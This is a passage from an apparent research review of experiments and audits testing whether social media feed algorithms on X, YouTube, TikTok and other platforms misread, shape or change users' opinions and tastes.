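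Bier published no data for that improvement. It may be the "small tweak" he announced on 13 July, which, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), shows people's posts more often to followers they follow back. His post is stronger evidence that the reply mechanism operated in the past than 65 replies can be, because he had access to the system and little reason to exaggerate its faults.

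### Feeds built on what people ask for

If feeds misread people, feeds built on people's stated wishes should leave them more satisfied. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment, reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). They first had 898 people react to 52 news posts and say how much they *actually* wanted to read each article and how much they would *ideally* want to. They then used these answers to train models that predicted both kinds of preference for ten of the articles from people's reactions to the other 42.

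In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 posts and then received one recommendation. This was the article that the model of actual preferences ranked highest for them, the one that the model of ideal preferences ranked highest, or a random one. For example, the ideal model was more likely to pick personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to pick a paternity scandal. Participants could accept the recommendation or take an article drawn at random from ten. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

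| Response | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading the article | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A company that counted clicks would choose the model of actual preferences, although readers who got its recommendations felt worse off and were less inclined to return. Both models beat random recommendations on every measure, so clicks and ideals each carry information about what people want. But people read only one article and said minutes later whether they wanted to come back, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have kept reading about personal finance.

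*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users set how much weight the ranking gives each basic value. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected the values they wanted and differed substantially from their engagement-driven feeds. Northwestern University (2026) reports that in an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users, people had a positive experience with a chronological feed and with one that diversified how extreme the posts were. Both feeds showed them less contentious content than an engagement-based feed did.

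*Bonsai*, a system built at Princeton for the social network Bluesky, accepts requests in plain language, such as a request for thoughtful posts by climate policy experts. A language model turns the request into a list of sources and rules about what to include, which the user can edit. It then scores posts against the rules, and the user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity affect the ranking.

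Fifteen people used Bonsai over several weeks. They found new material, filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts and felt more in control, but making a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some struggled with it. Their comments favoured combining a feed they had designed with one that learned from their behaviour. El Malki and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the major platforms were only beginning to try language models of this kind in their main products, partly because of cost, speed and safety. A study this small can show that such controls work for willing users, but most people may never open the settings.

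### The cost of steering by behaviour

Without such controls, people can steer a feed only by what they click and skip. *Twitter Thoughts For You* argues that this forces users to choose their interactions "on the basis of them being training data". Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyzes when steering a feed this way is worth the effort. As in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a considered self decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm optimizes for long engagement, but some users get more value from an item that holds them for less time.

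Suppose a woman plays music while she works. Calm music is worth 10 to her per round. Songs by her favourite singer are worth only 8 because they distract her, though they keep her listening for longer. The system plays the singer by default because many other users want that. If she accepts, she gets 8 every round. If she refuses the first song, she gets nothing in that round, but the system learns that she prefers calm music and plays it from then on. Both strategies yield 40 over five rounds, so refusing is better only if she looks further ahead than that.

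In general, she must look more than *r*(*b*) / (*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)) rounds ahead, where *r*(*b*) is the value of the item she prefers and *r*(*a*) is the value of the tempting one. If the singer's songs were worth 9, the threshold would be ten rounds, because the same sacrifice would bring a smaller gain. Users who look less far ahead give in every time, and Shirali describes them as aligned to the algorithm's objective. They behave as the algorithm would have chosen for them, although their tastes have not changed.

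A small button for showing disinterest makes steering less of a sacrifice, even if pressing it takes some effort, because the woman can press it and still listen to some of the distracting songs instead of giving them all up. If the singer holds her attention for twice as long as calm music and pressing the button reduces the value she gets by 1, the threshold falls from 5 rounds to 3.5.

In Shirali's model, users know exactly what each item is worth to them, and the algorithm correctly interprets what they do. Real users have a harder task because they must guess how the system will interpret a skipped song or an angry reply. A feed can therefore keep getting people's preferences wrong even when they know what they want and have the means to say so, because correcting it takes more patience than they have.

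### Whether to believe what people say

These audits judge feeds by what people say they want. An economist might object that such statements are a poor guide to what people actually want, as with the shoppers who praised independent bookshops but bought their books online. People may say they want serious news because it sounds good, or because they imagine having more free time. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, 60% of those offered the article that supposedly best matched their ideal preferences preferred a random one.

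Polls have the same weakness. Milli and colleagues cite a survey by Rathje and colleagues in which US adults thought that social media platforms amplify negative, emotional and hostile content but should not. Respondents gave up nothing by saying so. Attacks on the other side were also no rarer in the timelines that Milli and colleagues built from people's own ratings.

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, used six months of data from a mobile news app to compare the news categories users selected as interests with the ones they clicked in ordinary use. Among 698 users, the category a person clicked most was one of their stated interests 77% of the time. When Park shuffled the stated interests among users, the figure was still 62%, because many people choose the same popular categories.

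The overlap between the full lists was much lower. Park compared each person's stated interests with their three most-clicked categories, dividing the number of categories on both lists by the number on either. Someone who asks for politics, sport and business but mostly clicks on politics, celebrities and weather has one category in common out of five and scores 0.2, which was also the median. The mean was 0.23, against 0.16 for the shuffled lists. Some of the mismatch reflects a lack of data, since the mean was about 0.3 among people with at least five clicks.

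The recommender cannot be responsible for most of this gap. Where the app had logged a list of recommendations for the day, only 11% of the articles people opened were on it. About two thirds of all clicks came through headline sections, and others came through category tabs and the newsroom pages. People can depart from their stated interests without being prompted by recommendations, perhaps because of breaking news. A click also shows only that someone opened an article, not that they read it or were glad they did.

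In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 why their behaviour differed from their stated preferences. They chose participants who showed this gap, so the study cannot show how common it is. The participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the rating service NewsGuard considers unreliable. They blamed algorithms that put engagement first. Yet the researchers had measured their choices on a mock feed, where no platform had been learning from their behaviour.

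To reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, Kim and colleagues had participants design a feed for a fictional person. Participants chose more reliable sources than an engagement-maximising feed would, and thought the result more satisfying, but they also included entertaining and personally relevant posts. Choosing for someone else removes some of that pressure, but it also removes the temptations people face when using their own feeds, so the results may show what people consider a good feed better than what they would stick with.

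The objection weakens the case for replacing clicks with statements, but it does not show that clicks record people's ends. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, people still favoured the ideal recommendation after reading the article. That judgment is also a statement, but it is more informative than a preference stated in advance because it follows the experience. Replies on X, by contrast, are behaviour that takes effort, yet an angry reply can mean that the person never wanted to see the post. The evidence that recommenders misread people is strongest where a response has an obvious meaning other than approval, as here. It is much weaker for feeds as a whole, since Twitter's users slightly preferred the algorithmic feed to a chronological timeline.

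### Why one snapshot cannot show that ends changed

The audits of Twitter and X compared what people said they wanted with what their feeds showed at a single time. Suppose two women both say they dislike political quarrels, and both reply angrily to every one they see. One was like this before she joined. The other used to scroll past politics and came to care about winning arguments after three years of provocative posts. Their answers and feeds would be identical today, so an audit would give them the same result.

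A close match between a feed and its user's wishes does not rule out influence either. The teenager who gave up football for chess would now say he wants chess videos, and his feed is full of them. An audit would find no mismatch, even though the feed helped create the wish it now satisfies. A feed that changed people's tastes thoroughly enough would do better in an audit than one that left them unchanged.

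The chronological baseline has a similar problem. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has already shown them, so over time the algorithm also shapes the chronological timeline, which is meant to reflect the user's own choices. Authors may also learn to write the kind of post the algorithm rewards, which changes what both timelines can show. The audit would then understate the algorithm's total effect.

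Milli and colleagues did measure one change in people: participants felt worse about the other political side after reading the political tweets the algorithm chose. But participants reported this right after reading each tweet, and the feeling may have passed within the hour.

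## Randomised experiments on opinions and tastes

When researchers randomly assign people to different feeds, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the feeds. This solves the problem that audits face when they rely on a single snapshot.

A difference between groups in a randomised experiment can still come from changed circumstances or from changed preferences. The two are hard to separate in experiments on live feeds, because people given a new feed also learn different things and follow different accounts.

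The experiments in this section also cannot show that a system changes people because it gains from doing so, since they varied what people saw but not what the system stood to gain.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed only posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed they normally used, and randomly assigned them to one of the two for about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on the assigned feed and returning for a second survey. 4,965 people returned, and 85% of them said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

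About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default. The study therefore contains two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off. The table shows the results for all four groups as percentages of people, except in the row on priorities, which gives an average score out of 100.

| Outcome | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched on | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, switched off |
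|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Shares Republican priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Lacks a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Follows a political activist | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 11.8 |

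Switching the algorithm on raised the score for Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 points. It also made people more critical of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and of Ukraine's president. An index of all the questions about policy and current news moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 55th percentile. The change came mainly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views barely moved.

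Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. The index moved by 0.02, still in the conservative direction, which is well within what chance could produce. With 3,759 people, this half of the study was precise enough to rule out a shift back even a third as large as the shift from switching the algorithm on.

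The main effect comes from a much smaller group. Of the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, 626 stayed and 580 switched. The 5.5-point difference in views of the Trump investigations amounts to about 32 people among those 580. Answers to several related questions shifted in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but an experiment of this size still needs repeating.

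### Why switching off may not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it leads people to follow new accounts. For example, a man might use the chronological feed to read posts from his local newspaper and a few friends. When he switches to the algorithmic feed, it also shows him popular posts from strangers. One is a conservative activist whose posts about the border he finds gripping, so he follows her. If he later goes back to the chronological feed, he will still see her posts because he follows her.

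The study has evidence for several of these steps. The researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts on each person's two feeds. Conservative posts were 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3% more likely. Posts by political activists were 27% more common there, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common.

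People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. Switching it off did not change the kinds of account people followed. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched it on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. The researchers found no such difference before the experiment began.

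The evidence for these steps comes from small numbers of people. Only 556 of those who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, and the 3.7-point rise in following conservative accounts amounts to about ten people. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end.

The experiment also does not show that the new follows changed people's opinions, because the researchers randomised which feed people saw, not which accounts they followed. They also did not return people who had newly switched to the algorithmic feed to the chronological one to see whether their opinions lasted. They inferred persistence from the people who began on the algorithmic feed, some of whom may have used it for years.

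Beliefs could persist even if people follow no new accounts, since someone who has read that the Trump investigators are biased will not forget it when the feed changes. The table gives some support for this. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on held much the same opinions as its established users, but those established users were only slightly more likely to follow a conservative account than people who had stayed on the chronological feed (9.8% against 8.0%).

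That comparison was not randomised, however, because people had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that people who reject a default may differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as a wish for control.

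### Another reading of Meta's 2020 result

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

The experiment on X suggests that this result shows only that removing an algorithm does not quickly undo whatever it has already done, not that feed algorithms have no effect on opinions. Meta's participants had already been using the algorithm, so their experience corresponds to the last two columns of the table, where opinions did not change either. Unlike the experiment on X, Meta's included no one who switched the algorithm on for the first time.

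Studies in which people left Facebook fit this explanation, because leaving removes the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In a 2020 study, deactivation reduced support for Trump, although the result missed the significance threshold set in advance. But leaving Facebook also removes friends' posts, groups and an hour of distraction, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of followed accounts.

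Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* that Meta's 2020 research also found no effect on attitudes from changing how much people saw from sources on their own political side. Lasting follows do not readily explain this result, because the change also affected posts from sources people already followed. Meta's algorithm may have had less influence on opinions than X's.

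### Opinions, beliefs and ends

New follows are a change in a person's circumstances. Changes in opinion are harder to classify, because opinions depend on what people believe as well as what they want. A woman who wants her street to be safe may give crime a higher priority after seeing more posts about it. She still wants a safe street but now believes, rightly or wrongly, that its safety is under greater threat. Someone may likewise turn against Zelensky because of a claim about how he spends foreign aid, while still hoping for the same outcome in Ukraine.

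Party identity is closer to a lasting commitment, and it did not change. But it tends to change slowly, so seven weeks may have been too short. The experiment is good evidence that a deployed feed can change people's opinions, but it does not establish that their preferences changed, because the two feeds also gave them different information.

The study does not show whether X gained from people's new opinions. Switching the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but it also showed people more entertainment and more popular posts, averaging 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 on the chronological feed. Those posts could have kept people on X longer even if nobody had changed their mind.

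The conservative lean may have other causes. Gauthier and colleagues say their results may depend on the preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk. They also cite a study which found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, long before Musk bought the company, already favoured right-wing content. Conservative posts may simply have drawn more immediate reactions.

X's formula of August 2026 rewards predicted follows, so a system using it would gain when the man follows the activist, but not directly from his later opinion of Zelensky.

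### Adding and removing hostile posts

Piccardi and colleagues tested one kind of content instead of a whole algorithm. Their experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, ran on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. A browser extension left all feeds unchanged for three days, then altered the treatment groups' feeds for seven days while control groups kept their original feeds.

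A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. In one experiment, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed, which reduced people's exposure by 91%. In the other, it added about eleven hostile posts a day that matched the person's own politics, which increased exposure by 23%.

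Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. In the survey after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in partisan hostility in the United States. Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and −4.79 to −0.17.

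Short surveys within the feed gave slightly larger effects. In these surveys, anger also shifted by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, but neither effect was detectable after the experiment. Most participants (74%) said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they probably were not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

X's own algorithm had no detectable effect on affective polarisation over seven weeks, possibly because it changed people's feeds less than the extension did in the re-ranking experiment. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, political posts made up about 47% of the chronological feed and 50% of the algorithmic one, whereas the extension removed nearly all of one especially hostile kind of post. The re-ranking experiment shows that such posts can affect people's feelings, but not how much X's normal ranking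 does so.

Warmth towards the other party is closer to a preference than a view about a criminal investigation is, but it still depends partly on beliefs. A person who reads every day that the other party welcomes violence may like it less because they now think it is dangerous. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the change outlasted the reading, but nobody knows whether it lasted a month.

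The researchers' extension chose the treatment, so the experiment cannot show that X would cause such a change because it benefits from it. It does give some idea of whether X would benefit. Neither treatment detectably changed the time people spent on X, the number of sessions or how often they liked and reposted posts. People who saw more hostile posts liked 5.5% of posts, against 4.5% in their control group, and people who saw fewer liked 4.2%, against 5.0% in theirs. These differences suggest that X gains from hostility, but they are small enough to be due to chance. Among political posts, hostile ones got no more engagement than moderate ones. Over a week, making partisans more hostile brought X little measurable benefit, though a small benefit could add up over a year.

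### Slanted video recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, looked for changes after a single session of watching videos. They built a site that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In three of them, each person began with an assigned video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each subsequent video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

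The researchers took recommendations from YouTube and changed the balance between the two sides of the issue. A balanced slate had two videos on each side, while a slanted slate had three on the same side as the video just watched and one on the other.

Compared with balanced slates, slanted slates raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' picks by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' picks by 12 points. People choosing at random would also have shown a gap of about 12 points, because the slanted slates contained more videos from one side. Most of the apparent change in political preference could therefore have come from the change in what was available.

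Opinions barely changed on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), though the samples were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. The researchers found only two effects of slant, both in one of the minimum-wage experiments. Compared with balanced slates, slanted ones left conservatives 0.03 further to the right, and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 further to the right.

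The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" by showing people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions. The videos' political slant, liberal or conservative, did have a modest effect on moderates, which suggests that the survey could detect persuasion when it occurred.

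This is a very simple case of changed circumstances, since a different slate led to different picks while opinions stayed nearly the same. A recommender that treated the picks as evidence of a new taste would be wrong. If it then recommended more videos of the same kind, its records would show a steady political drift in someone whose views had hardly changed.

A short session is a weak test of claims about years of viewing, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, susceptible group. The recommendations also did not respond to anyone's personal viewing history, unlike YouTube's, which can. However, Liu and colleagues point out that many experiments have changed opinions with much less exposure. In their review of a decade of comparable studies in the journal *PNAS*, people spent a median of 101 seconds with the persuasive material.

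Slanted slates did not reliably increase viewing either. In one experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video watched 7.3 minutes longer with slanted slates, while in another, moderates who began with a conservative video watched 4.9 minutes less. Since opinions hardly changed, the extra viewing probably came from people enjoying the slate, not from being changed by it. The researchers set the slant themselves, so the experiments cannot show a recommender choosing it to increase later viewing.

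### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many services show people a predicted rating before they choose. In 2013, Adomavicius and colleagues ran laboratory experiments to test whether such predictions affect how much people say they like something. They showed participants made-up predictions presented as a recommender's. Participants who saw a high prediction for a television programme rated it higher after watching than those who saw a low one. This is an *anchoring* effect, in which a number people have just seen shifts their own estimate towards it. The effect was weaker when participants had reason to think the system unreliable.

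This design comes closer to isolating preferences than the feed experiments do, because everyone watched the same programme before rating it. But the prediction may have changed the ratings viewers gave without changing how much they enjoyed the programme. A viewer unsure whether an episode deserves three stars or four may choose four because that was the predicted rating. If the prediction changed the enjoyment itself, we might expect the viewer to be keener to watch the next episode, or to give the same high rating weeks later without seeing the prediction again.

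Anchoring can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme three stars and the system predicts four. If the prediction pulls the rating up to 3.4, the recorded error falls from 1 star to 0.6, even though the system has no more information about the viewer. An operator who judges systems by their accuracy could then favour one that sways its users. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this incentive may be present without any system pursuing it. The researchers in these experiments invented the predictions, so no recommender had selected them to raise its measured accuracy.

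### Learning about films

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, studied what happens before people watch a film. They used MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not show them. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into groups of three with nearly equal predictions. In each group, they randomly chose one film that the site could recommend, one that it could ask about in a survey but not recommend, and one that it would neither recommend nor ask about.

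Asking people about a film reminds them that it exists, so the survey films show the effect of mere exposure. The recommended films add information, because users can infer from a film's place among the site's "top picks" that the system predicts they will like it. The main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months.

By the stricter of two measures, people watched 1.2% of the films the site neither asked about nor recommended, 1.4% of those it only asked about and 3.2% of those it recommended. The looser measure, based on the ratings people entered, gave 1.2%, 2.3% and 3.6%. These figures cover only groups in which the site had shown at least one film. Recommendations therefore did more than remind people that a film existed, but the two measures give different estimates of the effect of exposure alone.

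For films they had not seen, users also said what rating they expected to give and how sure they were. On average, a recommendation did not make them more certain or bring their expectation closer to the site's prediction, but it did both when they had been unsure to begin with. Recommending a film also raised the chance that a user visited its details page from 1.2% to 5.7%. Users who visited these pages became more certain, and their expectations moved closer to the prediction.

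*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, reports that information had more influence than exposure, particularly on less experienced consumers.

This is good evidence that users' circumstances changed. A user who has never heard of a film learns that it exists, that the system predicts they will like it, and perhaps who is in it. They can then become far more likely to watch it without any change in the kind of film they enjoy.

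The experiment does not rule out a change in what people enjoy, however. Aridor and colleagues assume that each film has a fixed value to each user, which the user discovers by watching it. Their results fit that assumption, but they did not design their surveys to test it. Testing it would require checking whether the same person enjoys the same sort of film more after a series of recommendations.

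Over time, learning can also look like a new taste. Users were more certain about films similar to those they had already seen, and more likely to watch films they felt certain about. One recommended thriller may therefore lead a user to watch several more. The chess clips may have affected the teenager similarly, by showing him that he had been wrong to think chess dull.

MovieLens is also a poor place to look for changes made for profit, because it sells nothing and does not benefit when someone watches a particular film. The researchers chose at random which films it could recommend, so a film's place in the list did not depend on any later benefit to the site. Aridor and colleagues warn that a commercial platform could use the same influence to steer people towards whatever earns it more.

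### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign for about a week to persuade people to go to bed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that it had the opposite effect. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed.

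The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. Yet during the campaign, late-night use across the whole first group was 14.8% higher than in the second, and total use was 2.2% higher.

The differences outlasted the campaign. Total use remained about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Over those eight weeks, games also took up a 3.9% larger share of the recommendations than in the comparison group, and anime a 2.5% larger share. The shares for books and current affairs were 2.4% and 1.3% smaller.

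Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender data it had been missing. Suppose a woman likes celebrity videos but the system has underestimated how much. It rarely shows her any, so it collects little data that could correct its estimate. The campaign puts a celebrity video in her feed, she watches to the end, and the system raises its estimate of her interest. After the campaign, it keeps recommending celebrity videos and other videos that people with similar tastes watch. The researchers call this *forced exploration*, because the campaign made the system show videos it would not otherwise have shown.

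Two kinds of evidence support this explanation. The categories that gained the most recommendations tended to be those that celebrity fans had watched before the campaign. Time spent on live streams, which come from a separate part of the app, did not change, so people had not simply become fonder of the platform.

Other findings fit this explanation less well. If the system had learned that users liked celebrity content, celebrity videos should have made up a much larger share of recommendations after the campaign, but their share rose by only 0.6%, much less than that of games. The researchers also report the largest effects among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, as their theory predicts, but the differences between these users and others are not statistically significant. They could not observe the recommender's internal estimates, so they inferred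 the update from its later recommendations.

The effect is also surprisingly large for a single video of under thirty seconds. If the campaign worked only through the reminders, people who saw one because of the campaign used the app 93% more at night that week. A habit of staying up could explain some of the pattern. If late-night viewers prefer games and anime, more viewing at that hour would shift the recommendations toward them even without a discovery about celebrities.

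The researchers say the campaign changed users' circumstances. On this account, the woman already liked celebrity videos, and her feed began to show more of them. But nobody asked users what they wanted before or after, so the study can't rule out a change in taste. The recommender may also have misread what some users wanted. The man who watched street fights until one in the morning, for example, may have wanted to be asleep.

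This experiment comes closest to showing a system changing people because it benefits from the change, since the recommender apparently updated itself in a way that raised later use. But the platform's staff chose the initial intervention, and they meant it to reduce late-night viewing. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the system then responded to tastes it had newly detected, which a myopic recommender would also do. Nothing in the data suggests that it ever accepted less viewing to create those tastes.

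A company could still learn to use the effect. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms run such campaigns to find tastes the system has missed. If a company ran many campaigns and repeated those that led to more use two months later, it would be selecting for lasting effects on its users, much as it can with long A/B tests.

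## Evidence from platform records and automated test accounts

Platform records can cover months or years of a person's behavior, longer than most experiments, but they don't separate what the person wanted from what the system offered. If a man watched forty videos from far-right channels last month, his viewing history would look the same whether he went looking for them or YouTube recommended them.

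Automated test accounts, or bots, have a different weakness. A bot that always plays the top recommendation shows where the recommendations lead, but not what a person would have watched without them. The recommendations could be partisan and still be milder than what the people who get them would have chosen on their own.

Platform records and automated test accounts can show a change in circumstances, because they record what was shown to an account and what was watched on it. Any conclusion about changed preferences is an inference, since neither method measures what people want.

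### Bots that copy real viewers

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They selected 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 US desktop users. Thirty-two belonged to people who watched almost only centrist news, and 93 to people who watched far-right channels to varying degrees. The researchers over-sampled far-right histories because these made up only about 1% of those available.

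For each history, four bots logged in and watched its first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos from the real person's history. The other three instead followed simple rules. One always played the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the first 30 sidebar videos, and one picked at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

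The researchers scored each video by the politics of its channel, with 0 as neutral. The gap is the score of the videos a person chose minus the score of the videos a rule-following bot watched, so a positive gap means that the recommendations were milder than the person's own choices. The baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage, and it grew with the number of far-right videos in the person's first 60. By the study's rounded estimates for the top sidebar video, the gap is roughly 0.15 for someone with 40 far-right videos among those 60 and close to zero for someone with 40 centrist ones. These estimates describe averages and explain only 3% to 7% of the variation.

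The gap did not shrink as the bots watched more videos, which it would have done if recommendations led steadily towards extremes. After watching several far-right videos in a row, people went on to watch more of them, but bots with the same history that switched to recommendations generally watched milder videos. YouTube's recommendations therefore did not seem to give too much weight to such runs. Results were similar for far-left viewers and for bots that subscribed to their favourite channels.

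A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a viewer's habits do. Bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 or 120 videos, then switched to the history of a centrist viewer. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar looked like that of someone who had never watched far-right channels, regardless of how long the earlier history was. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90, and they persisted longer when the earlier history was longer. A person who loses interest in far-right videos can therefore stop most of these recommendations fairly quickly, provided they stop watching the videos.

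The results apply to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its recommender to reduce what it called borderline content. The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt that this affected the results but could not rule it out.

### How viewers reach extreme channels

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) examines what leads people to extreme videos if, for most of them, recommendations do not. The study recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020, for a median of 133 days each. Its browser extension saved the recommendations on each video page and whether the viewer subscribed to the channel, which ordinary browsing records leave out.

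Using lists compiled by experts, they classed some channels as extremist, such as those of white supremacists, and others as "alternative". The alternative group is broad, and the podcaster Joe Rogan's channel accounted for more than a fifth of its viewing time. Only 6% of participants watched any extremist channel and 15% any alternative one, and 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels.

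A channel's own subscribers accounted for 55% of views of extremist videos and 61% of views of alternative ones. Counting subscribers to any channel of the same type raises these figures to 85% and 93%. About half of the views followed a visit to a page outside YouTube, such as another social network. But outside links were almost as common for other videos, at about 41% of views, so they are less distinctive of extreme channels than subscriptions are.

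Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit hole" events by applying four conditions in turn.

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

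They describe the final figures as a lower bound. The last two conditions also mean that a lasting conversion would hardly show up in the count. Someone who follows one recommendation, subscribes, and watches the channel every night for a year adds only one event, because all the later views are classed as a subscriber's.

The study has some evidence that the demand came first. Many participants had answered questions about women and Black Americans in 2018, and those who scored high on hostile sexism spent far more time on these channels in 2020. Participants' attitudes were also stable, with a correlation of 0.79 between the two years for hostile sexism and 0.92 for racial resentment. But most of them were not new to YouTube in 2018. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube may already have radicalised susceptible users before it changed its recommender, in which case their subscriptions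 would be a lasting result of old recommendations, much like the accounts that X users kept following.

### Test accounts on TikTok

TikTok's recommendations rely less on subscriptions and more on how long people watch. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well users can correct these recommendations. They developed a way to clone an account by replaying its viewing signals to TikTok from a second account, so that accounts with the same history could then behave differently.

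An account that searched for cooking, watched 25 of the results and then watched every cooking video it was shown got 89 cooking videos in its next 200. An account that skipped everything got 17. For sports betting, the figures were 89 and 3. The researchers then used clones of a cooking account to test ways of expressing disinterest. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that marked it "Not Interested", about the same as for a new account. The button works, but users have to find it in the share menu or by pressing on the video.

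In the last phase, some accounts went back to watching the topic they had rejected. If they had previously skipped its videos, TikTok then showed them significantly more of the topic in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for betting. The topic returned less often after accounts had used "Not Interested". Kaplan and colleagues present its return as a failure of user control, though showing more cooking videos to an account that watches them is also a response to demand. The finding is more worrying for someone trying to give up gambling. If he watches a few betting videos in a weak moment, TikTok may wrongly treat this as evidence of what he wants on reflection.

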